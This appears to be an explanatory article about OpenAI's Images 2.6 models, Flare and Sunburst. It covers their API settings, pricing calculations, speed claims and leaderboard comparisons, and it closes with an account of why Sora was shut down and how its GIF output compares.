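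The two kinds of model can also work together. In *Developing sprite sheets with gpt-image-2*, one developer described generating a full animation with a video model and said that its frames could then serve as reference images. The video model would set the order of the legs and the timing of the steps, and the image model would only have to draw the character in each pose.

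## What do Flare and Sunburst offer developers, and at what price?

Developers who request an image from Images 2.6 through the API must specify either Flare, which is faster, or Sunburst, which is more precise. Both models cost the same per token and have the same settings, several of which ChatGPT doesn't show to users.

### When to use Flare and when Sunburst

Flare suits apps where someone is waiting for the picture. A shopper who wants to see a sofa in green, then grey, then with wooden legs will lose patience if each version takes a minute, and won't care much about a crooked seam. Sunburst makes more sense for a printed catalogue, where the seam has to be straight and the sofa has to match from page to page.

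OpenAI advises developers to choose which model to test based on the one they already use. Those who use 2.5 Flare or are satisfied with GPT-Image-2 should test 2.6 Flare first. Those who use 2.5 Sunburst or whose work is too hard for GPT-Image-2 should test 2.6 Sunburst. If Sunburst's pictures are good enough, they should then run the same prompts, reference images and settings through Flare, which may do the job in less time.

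A picture of a given size and quality should cost the same from Flare or Sunburst, because OpenAI's cost calculator has a single entry for both 2.6 models. Sunburst is then cheaper for any job that Flare gets wrong more often. Suppose a picture costs 2.5 cents, and a designer accepts nine in ten from Sunburst but only six in ten from Flare. Each accepted picture costs an average of 2.8 cents from Sunburst and 4.2 cents from Flare, before counting the designer's time. OpenAI recommends that companies track the cost per accepted image when they switch models.

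### What changed from the 2.5 models

When OpenAI introduced the names Flare and Sunburst in September, outside developers had trouble telling the models apart. Segmind, which sells access to image models, compared the two specifications in its guide *GPT Image 2.5 API* and found only two differences, the default size and a one-line description. Willison guessed from a sentence in OpenAI's documentation that Sunburst was the stronger model. OpenAI is clearer in its prompting guide, where it rates 2.5 Flare about level with GPT-Image-2 in image quality and 2.5 Sunburst higher.

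OpenAI gives no such ranking for the 2.6 models. A developer can't tell from the guide whether 2.6 Flare draws better than 2.5 Flare or is only faster. Other differences are easier to list:

| | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity setting (planning) | Not listed | Low, medium or high |
| Quality setting (visual detail) | Low to max | Low to max |
| Edits guided by markup | Yes | Yes |
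| SVG and animated GIF output | Not listed | Yes |
| Works in the Responses API | Yes | Apparently not |
| Pictures larger than 2560 × 1440 | Experimental | Yes |
| Dated version of the model | Yes | None listed |

In OpenAI's Responses API, which is built for conversations, a language model decides when to draw a picture and can refer back to earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, a documentation page, lists that model as available both there and in the simpler Image API, which handles one request at a time. The 2.6 models run only in the Image API, according to TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Flare* (2026), an entry in a software directory. OpenAI also names only the 2.5 models in its instructions for the Responses API. A developer whose chat assistant has to remember earlier pictures may therefore need to stay with 2.5, or write software that stores each picture and sends it back with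 the next request.

OpenAI lists a version of each 2.5 model with the release date in its name, such as gpt-image-2.5-flare-2026-09-08, which a company can keep using if the plain name later points to a newer version. It lists none for 2.6. A publisher halfway through illustrating a children's book might prefer an older model that stays the same to a better one that could change before the book is finished. But the older model won't be available forever, because OpenAI also retires models. It shut down GPT-Image-1 in October 2026, eighteen months after releasing it.

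### Complexity: how much the model plans

Almost every prompt leaves some details for the model to decide. In September Willison gave 2.5 Sunburst a line chart and asked it to "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully". The model added details he hadn't asked for: the raccoon wore glasses and a white lab coat and held a clipboard at a desk, with a mug, some printed charts and three books with readable titles.

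The new complexity setting controls how much the model plans before drawing. It can be low, medium or high, and both 2.6 models default to high. OpenAI suggests higher complexity for dense text, complicated layouts and objects that have to relate to each other in a certain way, and lower complexity for small edits such as a new background or a different sign.

To show the effect, OpenAI asked Sunburst for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship in a packed stadium, once at each level. The prompt didn't describe the trophy, the shirts or any lettering. At low complexity the trophy had a crown on it. At medium it had a laurel wreath, and the shirts had crests. Both pictures had a large banner in front of the team. At high complexity the word "CHAMPIONS" moved up into the stands, which left the foreground clear for the players.

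That looks like better planning, since a banner in front of the team hides the people the picture is about. But OpenAI made only one picture per level, and two pictures from the same prompt and settings can differ just as much. Ten pictures at each level would show whether the banner usually moves or moved only by chance. OpenAI expects little visible difference when the prompt already fixes the layout, text and style.

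Edit requests run at high complexity by default, which suits them poorly. OpenAI warns that higher complexity can take longer and introduce unwanted changes, and recommends starting at low when only one detail should change. A developer who upgrades from 2.5 without changing the code could find that the model now changes things it used to leave alone, and would have to set a lower complexity in every edit request to prevent this.

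Developers can't read the plan, either. OpenAI's language models can return a summary of their reasoning, but GPT-Image-2.6 doesn't support this. If a sign ends up in the wrong place, the developer sees only the finished picture and has to guess why.

Planning seems to take extra time but add nothing to the price, since OpenAI charges no separate fee for it. The only inputs to OpenAI's price calculator are the model, the quality and the size, so TrustList is probably mistaken in saying that the complexity setting also affects the price of a picture.

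### Quality: how much detail it draws

The quality setting controls fine detail, such as the weave of a fabric or small lettering. Developers can set it to low, medium, high, xhigh or max. With auto, the default, the model selects the level.

An image of a restaurant menu shows how quality differs from complexity. If the prices appear next to the wrong dishes, the problem is the layout, and the developer should try higher complexity. If the prices are in the right place but the digits are smudged, higher quality is more likely to help. OpenAI recommends changing only one setting at a time and repeating each request, to see which change made the difference.

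OpenAI recommends low quality for quick drafts. Flare takes six seconds at this setting, the fastest time in the launch post. For final pictures, OpenAI suggests comparing the higher levels. For the 2.5 models, it advised using xhigh or max only when a lower level had failed, because a higher setting doesn't always produce a better picture. That advice probably still applies, especially since quality, unlike complexity, changes the price.

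Auto is convenient, but it makes costs harder to predict because the resulting quality and size depend on the picture. OpenAI tells developers to choose a specific quality and size when they estimate costs.

### Markup: showing the model where to edit

Markup helps with edits that are hard to describe in words. If a shelf holds six white mugs and a developer asks for a change to "the second one from the left, behind the kettle", an image model may edit the wrong one. With markup, the developer sends a drawing that points to the right mug, much as ChatGPT users have been able to pin comments to a spot since Images 2.5.

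OpenAI describes the procedure as follows:

1. The developer keeps the original photo as it is and sends it as the first picture in an edit request.
2. The circles, arrows or sketches go into a separate PNG file with a transparent background. It must have the same width and height as the photo.
3. The prompt describes the change and lists what should stay the same.

The photo and the drawing can each have up to 16,777,216 pixels (equivalent to 4,096 by 4,096), and the drawing can't exceed 50 MB. Their dimensions must match once the photo is upright. Developers of phone apps could miss this, because phones often store an upright photo sideways with an instruction to rotate it. If the request includes more pictures, the markup applies only to the first, and the model uses the others as references.

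OpenAI's example is a photo of a kitchen with a striped vase on the table. The overlay has a red circle around the vase, and the prompt asks the model to make the vase solid cobalt blue, to leave its shape, the dried stems and the rest of the kitchen unchanged, and to remove the red circle. Without that last instruction, the model could draw the circle in the edited image, even though it was never part of the photo. OpenAI says both Flare and Sunburst made the vase blue, kept the stems and left out the circle. It doesn't guarantee that the rest of the kitchen stayed the same, and tells readers to compare it with the original.

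The older way to mark a region is with a mask, a second picture whose transparency shows which area to change. Like a hand-drawn circle, a mask only guides these models, which may not follow its outline precisely. A request can't contain both a mask and markup. Markup is easier to build into an app, because the user can draw on the screen, and it can show more than a location. For example, an arrow could show which way to move a chair, and a rough outline could show the shape of a new lamp.

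### SVG: pictures made of shapes

If a company enlarges a PNG logo 200 pixels wide to fill a sign, each pixel covers a much larger area, and the edges turn blocky or blurred. An SVG file avoids this because it contains instructions such as "draw a circle with its centre here and a radius of 40, and fill it with red". Software redraws the image from these instructions at each size, so the circle has a clean edge on a business card and on the side of a van.

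This is why designers usually want logos and icons as SVGs. They can also change the red to blue by editing one value, or delete a shape without repainting what was behind it. The format suits flat areas of colour and clear outlines. A photo of a terrier would work badly as an SVG because the fur alone might need many thousands of shapes.

There are two well-known ways for software to make an SVG. One is to trace a finished picture. The program groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and fits curves around the edges of each group. The result can look very close to the original, but it is often hard to edit. Because the program doesn't identify shapes or text, it may turn a circle into a dozen slightly uneven curves, and it turns letters into outlines that can't be edited as text.

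The other way is to have a language model write the drawing code directly. Such code can be tidy, with a real circle and real text, but the model has to position everything using numbers alone. Willison (2026), in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, tried this with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, asking for a 1970s-style poster about saving the kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand. He called the final poster "pretty solid", but it took several rounds. Some of the text didn't fit inside its rounded label, and the program he was using didn't display SVGs to the model, so Willison had to send it pictures of the faults.

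OpenAI's method combines elements of both. The image model makes a picture, and a second model writes the SVG from it. The second model is almost certainly a language model rather than a tracing program, because OpenAI reports its reasoning tokens separately in the API's response, and a tracing program wouldn't have any. Developers with the right access can choose which model writes the SVG and how much it reasons.

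In principle, this should give better-composed drawings than code written from the prompt alone, because the model writing the code works from a picture. It can still make mistakes, since the SVG only has to resemble the picture. The complexity and quality settings apply to the reference picture, so raising them won't necessarily make the final curves cleaner.

The returned SVG file contains only static shapes. OpenAI rules out scripts, links to outside files and embedded pixel images. The ban on embedded images is useful because a converter could otherwise wrap a PNG in an SVG file, and the result would blur when enlarged, like any other PNG.

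The API makes one SVG per request but can't revise it, because edits neither accept nor return SVGs. If a bakery likes its new logo but wants a thicker ear of wheat, a designer can change the shape by hand, or a language model can rewrite the code. Flare and Sunburst can only start again, and may draw a different ear of wheat. Willison's main argument for pictures made of code is that people can keep editing them without the odd side effects of image models. A developer who expects many revisions might therefore do better to ask a language model for the SVG from the start.

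OpenAI documents the export for the API, but ChatGPT may not have a button for it. ChatGPT users can ask for SVG code, as Willison did with Gemini, though they might not get the same two-step process.

The evidence on how good the SVGs look comes from OpenAI. It had both models draw a logo for an invented bakery called Field & Flour. The prompt asked for flat design, few strokes and no gradients unless essential, which is about as easy as vector art gets. TrustList looked for independent tests of Flare after the launch and found none. A harder test would be a detailed map or a poster with thirty words. Testers would also need to open the file in an editor, because messy code can still produce a good-looking logo.

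### What a request can contain

Both 2.6 models accept requests at the Image API's two endpoints, or addresses, for generations and edits.

To get a GIF, the developer sets the output format to "gif". The generations endpoint makes GIFs from a text prompt alone, and the edits endpoint animates an existing photo. Besides the frame count and delay, the developer can set the size of each frame, so 512 by 512 gives a GIF of that size however many frames it has. OpenAI doesn't accept masks with GIF requests, so a developer who wants only the dog's paw to move has to say so in the prompt. Because GIF output is still in preview, an account also needs access to it, so a company should make a test request before promising animations to its customers.

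The other limits are generous for most purposes:

- A prompt can be up to 32,000 characters long, or roughly 5,000 words of English.
- One request can return up to ten pictures.
- The width and height of a still picture must be multiples of 16, neither side can exceed 3,840 pixels, and the longer side can be at most three times the shorter one.
- Still pictures come as PNG, JPEG or WebP, and PNG and WebP can have a transparent background. OpenAI recommends JPEG when speed matters, because it's faster than PNG.

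An app can also show up to three unfinished versions of a still picture while the model works, which makes the wait feel shorter. GIFs and SVGs don't support this, so a user who asks for an animation sees nothing until the whole file is ready. The developer may want to show something else in the meantime.

### What does a picture cost?

Both models cost $5 per million text input tokens, $8 per million image input tokens and $30 per million image output tokens, according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. Cached input, which the system has recently processed and can reuse, costs $1.25 per million tokens for text and $2 for images. The 2.5 models have the same rates.

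Suppose a furniture shop sends a prompt of 200 tokens and a photo of a sofa that comes to 1,000 tokens, and gets back a picture of 4,000 tokens:

- text input: 200 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $0.001
- image input: 1,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.008
- image output: 4,000 × $30 / 1,000,000 = $0.12

The total is $0.129, or about 13 cents, and the output accounts for 93% of it. Shortening the prompt would save almost nothing. Lowering the quality could save a lot, as the token counts OpenAI published for the image models before GPT-Image-2 show. The costs below apply the current rate of $30 per million to those counts:

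| Quality | Square, 1024 × 1024 | Cost | Portrait, 1024 × 1536 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 272 tokens | 0.8 cents | 408 tokens | 1.2 cents |
| Medium | 1,056 tokens | 3.2 cents | 1,584 tokens | 4.8 cents |
| High | 4,160 tokens | 12.5 cents | 6,240 tokens | 18.7 cents |

Each step up in quality roughly quadrupled the cost. The sofa example uses 4,000 tokens, about as many as a high-quality square picture used to take.

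The 2.6 models may need far fewer tokens. OpenAI provides a calculator for these models instead of a fixed table, and one of its estimates is 824 output tokens, which cost just under 2.5 cents. With that count, the sofa picture costs 3.4 cents instead of 13. The saving probably began with the previous generation. Segmind made 14 test calls to the 2.5 models and reported that they used about a quarter as many tokens as GPT-Image-2. OpenAI had not changed its image rates since April, so if Segmind's result holds generally, the price of a picture fell by about three quarters.

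At 3.4 cents each, pictures of the sofa in twenty rooms would cost about 67 cents. The shop might pay half that if it can wait, because OpenAI lists a second set of prices for both models at exactly half the normal rates. These are most likely for batch processing, in which a developer submits many requests together and collects the results later, because OpenAI is winding down its other half-price service, Flex, and isn't adding new models to it. A batch of pictures from Sunburst would then cost less than the same pictures from Flare at the normal rate.

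The discount for cached input may be harder to get. For GPT-Image-2 and the 2.5 models, OpenAI applies cached prices only in the Responses API, where the 2.6 models don't seem to run. Unless OpenAI has changed this rule for 2.6, the shop pays the full $8 rate all twenty times it sends the same sofa photo. Caching the photo for the last nineteen pictures would save only about 11 cents in total.

An app can show unfinished versions of a picture during the wait, but each one adds 100 output tokens, or 0.3 cents. Three of them would raise the cost of an 824-token picture by more than a third. OpenAI also charges 10% more to process data in a particular region for models released on or after 5 March 2026, which would include Images 2.6. Edits with markup have no additional fee.

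These estimates don't apply to SVGs, because the developer pays for the reference picture and then for the language model that writes the file. OpenAI's guide doesn't name the model that usually writes it, but the API's response does. If the file took 5,000 tokens, for example, writing it would cost 5 cents at the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol or 20 cents at the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. Either way, the code would cost more than an 824-token reference picture.

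### How does OpenAI charge for GIFs?

OpenAI lists no separate price for GIFs and doesn't explain in its guide how it counts their frames. If the model draws all the frames on one canvas, which seems likely, a GIF might cost about as much as one large picture. If OpenAI charges for each frame as a separate picture, the default GIF would cost nine times as much as a still, and the longest one sixteen times.

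If one picture takes 824 tokens, a nine-frame GIF would cost 2.5 cents under the first method and 22 cents under the second. A greeting-card company that makes 10,000 GIFs would pay about $250 or $2,200. The true cost could also fall in between, because a canvas large enough for nine frames may need more tokens than an ordinary still.

Before placing the order, the company should generate one test GIF with the frame count, size and quality it plans to use, then another with fewer frames, and compare their token counts. If the counts barely differ, a shorter loop won't save much money.

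## How fast and how good is Images 2.6?

OpenAI says that Images 2.6 generates images 50% faster than before, and that Flare can finish one in as little as six seconds at low quality. The 50% claim doesn't specify what "before" refers to or how large or detailed the images were. The six-second figure is more specific, but it describes the fastest case at the lowest setting.

### What does "50% faster" mean?

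"Before" most likely means Images 2.5, the previous model. "50% faster" could mean that the wait is half as long or that the model makes 50% more pictures in the same time. OpenAI was clearer in September, when it wrote that Images 2.5 had cut latency, the time between sending a request and receiving the result, by up to 50% compared with Images 2.0.

Suppose Images 2.0 took 40 seconds per picture. This number is only an illustration. If Images 2.5 halved it, a picture took 20 seconds, and the new claim could then mean any of four things:

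| Meaning of "50% faster" | Compared with 2.5 (20 seconds) | Compared with 2.0 (40 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the wait | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| One and a half times the output | about 13 seconds | about 27 seconds |

The last column is implausible because it would make Images 2.6 no faster than Images 2.5, or even slower. That leaves 10 or about 13 seconds per picture. Few people would notice that three-second difference for one picture, but ten rounds of edits would take 100 or 133 seconds, compared with 200 on Images 2.5.

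OpenAI's previous speed claim held up well in testing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that Images 2.5 took less than half as long as GPT-Image-2, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts* (2026). That result makes the new claim more believable, but it isn't a test of Images 2.6.

Developers may also see a smaller gain than OpenAI advertises, because both 2.6 models plan at high complexity by default, which can take longer. A fair test would send the same prompt to 2.5 Flare and 2.6 Flare at the same size and quality, perhaps fifty times each. Alternating the requests would keep changes in server load from favoring one model.

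### Six seconds

"As little as six seconds" is the shortest wait, but a developer would also want to know the typical time and the time within which 95% of requests finish. If nine requests in ten take six seconds and the tenth takes thirty, the average is 8.4 seconds, but one customer in ten may think the app has frozen.

TrustList wrote that OpenAI publishes no latency figures for either 2.6 model. The six-second figure is an exception, but it covers only Flare at low quality. It also doesn't show how long GIFs take, which was a couple of minutes for Mstimaj in ChatGPT.

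Microsoft AI claims in *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* that MAI Image 2.6 Flash, the smaller of its two current models, is 2.8 times faster than GPT-Image-2 at medium quality. In the example above, that would mean about 14 seconds per picture, which is faster than Images 2.5, at 20 seconds, and about level with Images 2.6 or slightly slower. The comparison is rough because Microsoft named a quality level and OpenAI didn't.

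For a company that needs thousands of pictures, the number it can request per minute may matter more than the wait for each one. In April, a developer replying to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Image-2 complained that the highest limit for OpenAI's image models was 250 images a minute, while they could send 5,000 requests a minute to Google's Nano Banana 2. At those limits, 10,000 greeting cards would take at least 40 minutes with OpenAI and two minutes with Google. OpenAI may have raised its limit since.

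### How do votes become a score?

The best-known image rankings come from Arena, where visitors compare two pictures made from the same prompt, without seeing the models' names, and pick the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess.

In the simplest version of Elo, the winner of each vote takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. Suppose a vote can move at most 10 points, and one model has an 80% chance of winning. If it wins, it gains 2 points, and if it loses, it gives up 8. After many votes, the scores settle where the gains and losses balance.

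The expected share of votes for the higher-scoring model depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the gap is *d*, the share is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 100 gives 64%.

This formula shows how unusual OpenAI's lead was in April. In February, GPT-Image-1.5 led Arena's text-to-image ranking with 1,248 points to 1,237 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, according to lmlearning.cn's *Text-to-Image Arena 文生图模型排行榜* (2026). An 11-point gap means voters would prefer OpenAI's picture about 52% of the time. GPT-Image-2 then entered the ranking with 1,512 points. Its lead of 242 points over Nano Banana 2 corresponds to 80% of votes. Its leads in editing were smaller, at 125 points for changes to one picture and 90 for edits that use several.

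OpenAI announced the 242-point lead within hours of the launch, and later votes may have changed it. By late November Arena's ranking was more crowded. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 had entered it in eleventh place with 1,296 points. Nano Banana 2 had been second in April with a lower score. IT之家 also points out that Arena measures voters' preferences rather than models' abilities, and that models whose scores differ by less than the margin of error count as tied.

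### How did OpenAI's models compare with their rivals?

Artificial Analysis runs a similar blind vote. Its late September table came out about six weeks before Images 2.6, so OpenAI's newest entries are the 2.5 models. The first four columns below come from its *Text to Image Leaderboard*, and the last is calculated from those scores with the Elo formula.

| Model | Company | Score | Price per 1,000 images | Expected share of votes for 2.5 Sunburst |
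|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst (max quality) | OpenAI | 1,195 | $211 | – |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare (max quality) | OpenAI | 1,189 | $211 | 51% |
| GPT-Image-2 (high quality) | OpenAI | 1,171 | $211 | 53% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 1,153 | $60 | 56% |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | 1,148 | $39 | 57% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1,124 | $67 | 60% |
| Muse Image | Meta | 1,112 | $10 | 62% |
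| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | Alibaba | 1,088 | $40 | 65% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | 1,079 | $90 | 66% |

OpenAI's models took the top three places, but their lead was small. Voters would prefer Microsoft's picture to Sunburst's about 43% of the time, and Microsoft's costs less than a fifth as much. Meta's model would win 38% of votes against Sunburst and costs one cent a picture. OpenAI's DALL·E 3, from 2023, scores 776 and would win about 8%.

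The best-ranked picture isn't the fastest or cheapest one. Artificial Analysis tested Flare and Sunburst at max quality, where a picture cost 21 cents, more than eight times the 2.5 cents from OpenAI's calculator. Flare's six seconds are for low quality, at the other end of the same setting, so a company may well not get the top-ranked quality at that speed.

Flare and Sunburst differed by only 6 points, and each score had a margin of error of 9, so the vote doesn't reliably show which is better. Sunburst may still be worth using for precise edits, as OpenAI recommends, because a text-to-image vote only compares new pictures made from a single prompt.

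Images 2.6 would probably score close to 2.5. 2.5 Sunburst scored 24 points higher than GPT-Image-2, which corresponds to winning 53% of votes against it, and OpenAI presented 2.6 as a smaller update that focused more on speed and control. That score would have kept 2.6 at or near the top in September, though a rival could have overtaken it since.

Artificial Analysis scores from different dates are hard to compare. Between June and late September, GPT-Image-2 fell from 1,339 to 1,171 and GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 1,265 to 1,105. The models had not become worse at drawing, and both fell by roughly 160 points, so Artificial Analysis had probably shifted its scale. In the September table, an older model called FLUX.2 [dev] has exactly 1,000 points and no margin of error, which suggests that Artificial Analysis now measures the others against it.

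Companies also choose which ranking to advertise. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the company's model came second in August, 79 points above its predecessor. Microsoft later reported second place for text-to-image on Artificial Analysis, but by late September the model was fifth there. For image editing, Microsoft reported first place on Artificial Analysis and second on Arena, so OpenAI's lead in making new pictures didn't necessarily extend to changing existing ones.

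Professionals may also want different things from a model than Arena's voters do. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a comparison by thirteen people who produce images for a living. They found GPT-Image-2 precise and good at following instructions, but slow. They preferred FLUX.2 Klein for quick exploration, Nano Banana 2 for fast revisions, and Qwen Image 2 for controlled edits. The complaint about speed may no longer apply, because OpenAI has since released two faster models.

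The same comparison included real photographs. GPT-Image-2 ranked above them overall but had no statistically clear advantage when evaluators compared the two directly. This can happen because an overall rank also depends on results against the other competitors. The expected shares in the table are also estimated from overall scores, so they may differ from the results of direct comparisons between two models.

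### Was OpenAI the first to generate GIFs directly?

An earlier AI model could already generate GIFs directly, although some press coverage credited OpenAI with the first. Hotshot-XL, a free model released in October 2023, worked alongside the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to turn a text prompt into a one-second GIF of eight frames. It was a small project, and its GIFs were rough by today's standards.

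Images 2.6 may be the first image model from one of the largest AI companies to offer GIF as an output format, in the same menu as PNG and JPEG. This is mainly more convenient, since developers were already making GIFs from OpenAI's earlier models with a short script.

OpenAI's large rivals animate pictures with video models instead. In July 2025, Google began letting subscribers to its Gemini app turn a photo into an eight-second clip with sound, and xAI added short clips to Grok the following month. Free software can convert such a clip to a GIF.

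Converting a video clip from Google or xAI into a GIF is probably worth the extra step for a dog running convincingly across a garden, but not for a cartoon owl blinking in a group chat. A blind vote between these converted clips and GIFs from Images 2.6 would be a much better test than asking which company was first.

### What do the rankings miss?

Arena and Artificial Analysis ask voters to compare still pictures, so a high score doesn't show that a model can make a good GIF. A high-scoring model could draw a beautiful terrier but move the wrong leg, while a lower-scoring one might draw a plainer dog but keep it steady through all nine frames, which would matter more in a loop.

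The OmniContext benchmark checks whether a model can put a person or object from a reference picture into a new picture without changing how they look. In results from May 2026, GPT-Image-2 had the highest average, 9.24 out of 10, and the next model had 8.92, according to Wizwand's *subject consistent image generation on omnicontext*. This is good evidence that GPT-Image-2 does well at the kind of task that saved reference images support, such as drawing the same dog asleep and then in a birthday hat. But OmniContext doesn't check whether the dog would stay in the right place from one frame to the next.

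Tests for video models come closer. VBench, a widely used set of them, separately scores the steadiness of the subject and background, flicker, and the amount of movement. The movement score is necessary because nine copies of the same photo would be perfectly steady. A tester could apply similar measures to GIFs, with some allowance for the format. In a nine-frame loop, a paw has to jump a long way between frames, and software built for smooth video might count that as a fault.

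The editing rankings mostly measure how good the result is after one request, while OpenAI promises that characters, products and brand details will stay consistent over several rounds. A tester could check this by asking for changes that cancel out, such as painting a white kitchen wall green and then white again, and repeating the pair five times. After these ten edits, the picture should match the original, and any difference in the cups, the floor or the light would show how much the model had changed by accident. Running the same test on 2.5 and 2.6 would show whether the newer model is more consistent.

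Votes are also a poor way to judge SVGs, because voters see only the picture, not the code behind it. A useful benchmark would include a small edit to a logo, such as changing one colour or moving one letter, and record how long the edit took and whether anything else changed.

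## Why does OpenAI offer GIFs after closing Sora?

OpenAI shut down the last part of Sora, its video generator, on 24 September 2026 and released a GIF maker six weeks later. The company doesn't seem to have said publicly whether the two decisions are connected. The GIF maker is most likely an extension of OpenAI's image editing, though it probably also appealed to the company because it offers a little of what Sora did and needs far less computing power.

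### What was Sora?

Sora turned written descriptions into short, realistic videos. OpenAI previewed it in February 2024 with clips up to a minute long, but didn't release it until December, when paying ChatGPT users got a faster version called Sora Turbo, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024). VentureBeat reported that many other companies offered video models by then, and that Sora Turbo had a mixed reception.

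OpenAI tried again on 30 September 2025 with Sora 2, which could generate speech and sound effects to match the picture. It was also better at physics, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), which gives the example of a basketball player missing a shot. An older model might have moved the ball into the hoop anyway, while Sora 2 would make it bounce off the backboard.

The new model came with an app, also called Sora, that looked a lot like TikTok. People scrolled through a feed of generated clips and could put themselves and their friends into new ones. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that the app at first ran only on iPhones and required an invitation. OpenAI wanted some of the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on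 Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

The app went viral, and copyright disputes began within days. At first, Sora 2 could generate copyrighted characters unless their owners asked OpenAI to block them, and users made clips of Mario and Pikachu. On 3 October OpenAI promised owners finer control. Three days later the chairman of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large American film studios, criticised OpenAI's approach. A Japanese trade group whose members include Studio Ghibli and the games company Square Enix asked OpenAI to stop using its members' work.

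Other disputes were about real people, especially dead ones. Relatives of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Kobe Bryant urged OpenAI to act against hurtful clips of the three men. OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and let the estates of other dead celebrities opt out. As with the characters, this meant a family usually had to find out about the clips and complain before OpenAI acted.

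### How did OpenAI close it?

OpenAI was still adding features to Sora days before it announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing it. It gave developers longer clips and sharper video on 12 March and added an editor to the app on 19 March, according to a timeline by TechInformed.

OpenAI closed Sora's app and website on 26 April and its API on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Users could export their videos, and OpenAI said it would eventually delete whatever remained on its servers. People who had bought Sora credits could spend them on Codex.

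Developers had exactly six months to move off Sora, the minimum notice that OpenAI promises for most of its models. OpenAI usually recommends a replacement when it retires a model. For example, it told developers who used DALL·E 3 to switch to one of its GPT-Image models. But *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, gives no replacement for Sora 2, so anyone who had built a video app on Sora had to find another supplier.

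OpenAI did not explain the closure in its farewell post, as 9to5Google pointed out. A spokesperson's statement in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* mentions focus and growing demand for computing power, but in a sentence about what Sora's researchers would do next, so it only hints at an explanation.

News organisations were more direct. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to concentrate its staff and computers on fewer things, and that Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was moving resources to more profitable work. NBC News noted that the closure came ahead of OpenAI's expected public share sale, which would give the company another reason to drop an expensive product,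 though this was speculation.

These accounts are consistent with each other, and none of them includes the disputes over faces and characters as a reason for the closure. Those disputes may still have made Sora less attractive to keep, since OpenAI had to handle complaints from studios and families. But by the time Sora closed, one of the largest owners of famous characters had become a partner.

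### The Disney deal and the research team

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora for three years and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The agreement lasted a little over three months. A source familiar with the matter told Axios that no money changed hands.

Disney said that it respected "OpenAI's decision to exit the video generation business", according to SemiWiki's *OpenAI shutters AI video generator Sora in abrupt announcement*. OpenAI had announced only that it was closing an app and an API. Disney's broader description seems more accurate, because OpenAI also dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*. OpenAI had first announced such plans in February 2025.

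OpenAI kept the research team. The spokesperson said the team would continue to work on "world simulation" to advance robotics. This means building models that predict how objects move and react to one another. A robot reaching for a mug has to predict whether the mug will slide, tip over or stay put, and a video model has to predict much the same thing to draw the next second of a clip. So the research could still be valuable to OpenAI even if selling the videos wasn't.

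### How many people used Sora, and what did it cost?

The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that the Sora app had 100,000 downloads on its first day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*. Such firms don't have Apple's counts, so they estimate downloads from other data, such as an app's position in the charts. The best-known figure came from Bill Peebles, then OpenAI's head of Sora, who announced in October 2025 that the app had reached a million downloads in less than five days, faster than ChatGPT had.

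Interest then fell quickly. By January 2026 Sora was no longer among the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the US, and downloads had dropped 45%, according to TechCrunch figures cited by Axios. Downloads reflect only new users, but outside estimates suggest that actual use also fell, from a peak of about a million users to below 500,000.

Outsiders also estimated that Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, which a rough check makes believable. OpenAI's starting price for developers was 10 cents per second of video from the standard model. At that price, $1 million a day would buy a million ten-second clips, or one for each user at Sora's peak. OpenAI's real costs probably differed from its prices, so the check supports only the estimate's order of magnitude.

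A dollar per user per day is about $30 a month. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, and that revenue also has to cover everything else in ChatGPT. Many people used the Sora app for free, and to cover their usage with advertising, OpenAI would have needed to earn an unusually large amount from each user.

TikTok's users film their own videos, so TikTok pays to store and show them but not to make them. OpenAI also had to pay to generate every Sora clip, including failed attempts and clips that a user made for three friends. Generating a clip cost the same whether nobody watched it or millions of people did. More users therefore meant much higher costs.

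A GIF costs less than a Sora clip, mostly because it is shorter. At the starting price, a developer paid 80 cents for an eight-second Sora 2 clip, or 10 cents per second. A nine-frame GIF might cost between 2.5 and 22 cents, depending on how OpenAI counts the frames. It lasts only 1.8 seconds, so it would cost 1.4 to 12 cents per second, which at the upper end is slightly more than Sora.

### What do GIFs keep of Sora?

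Like Sora, the GIF maker can produce movement from a sentence or a photo. Most of what made Sora impressive is missing:

| | Sora 2 and its app | GIFs from Images 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Text or a picture | Text, a photo or a sketch |
| Sound | Speech and sound effects | None |
| Typical length | About ten seconds | About two seconds |
| Movement | Smooth, with fairly realistic physics | A few separate poses |
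| Corrections | A video editor, added just before the closure | Changes to the speed or to a single frame |
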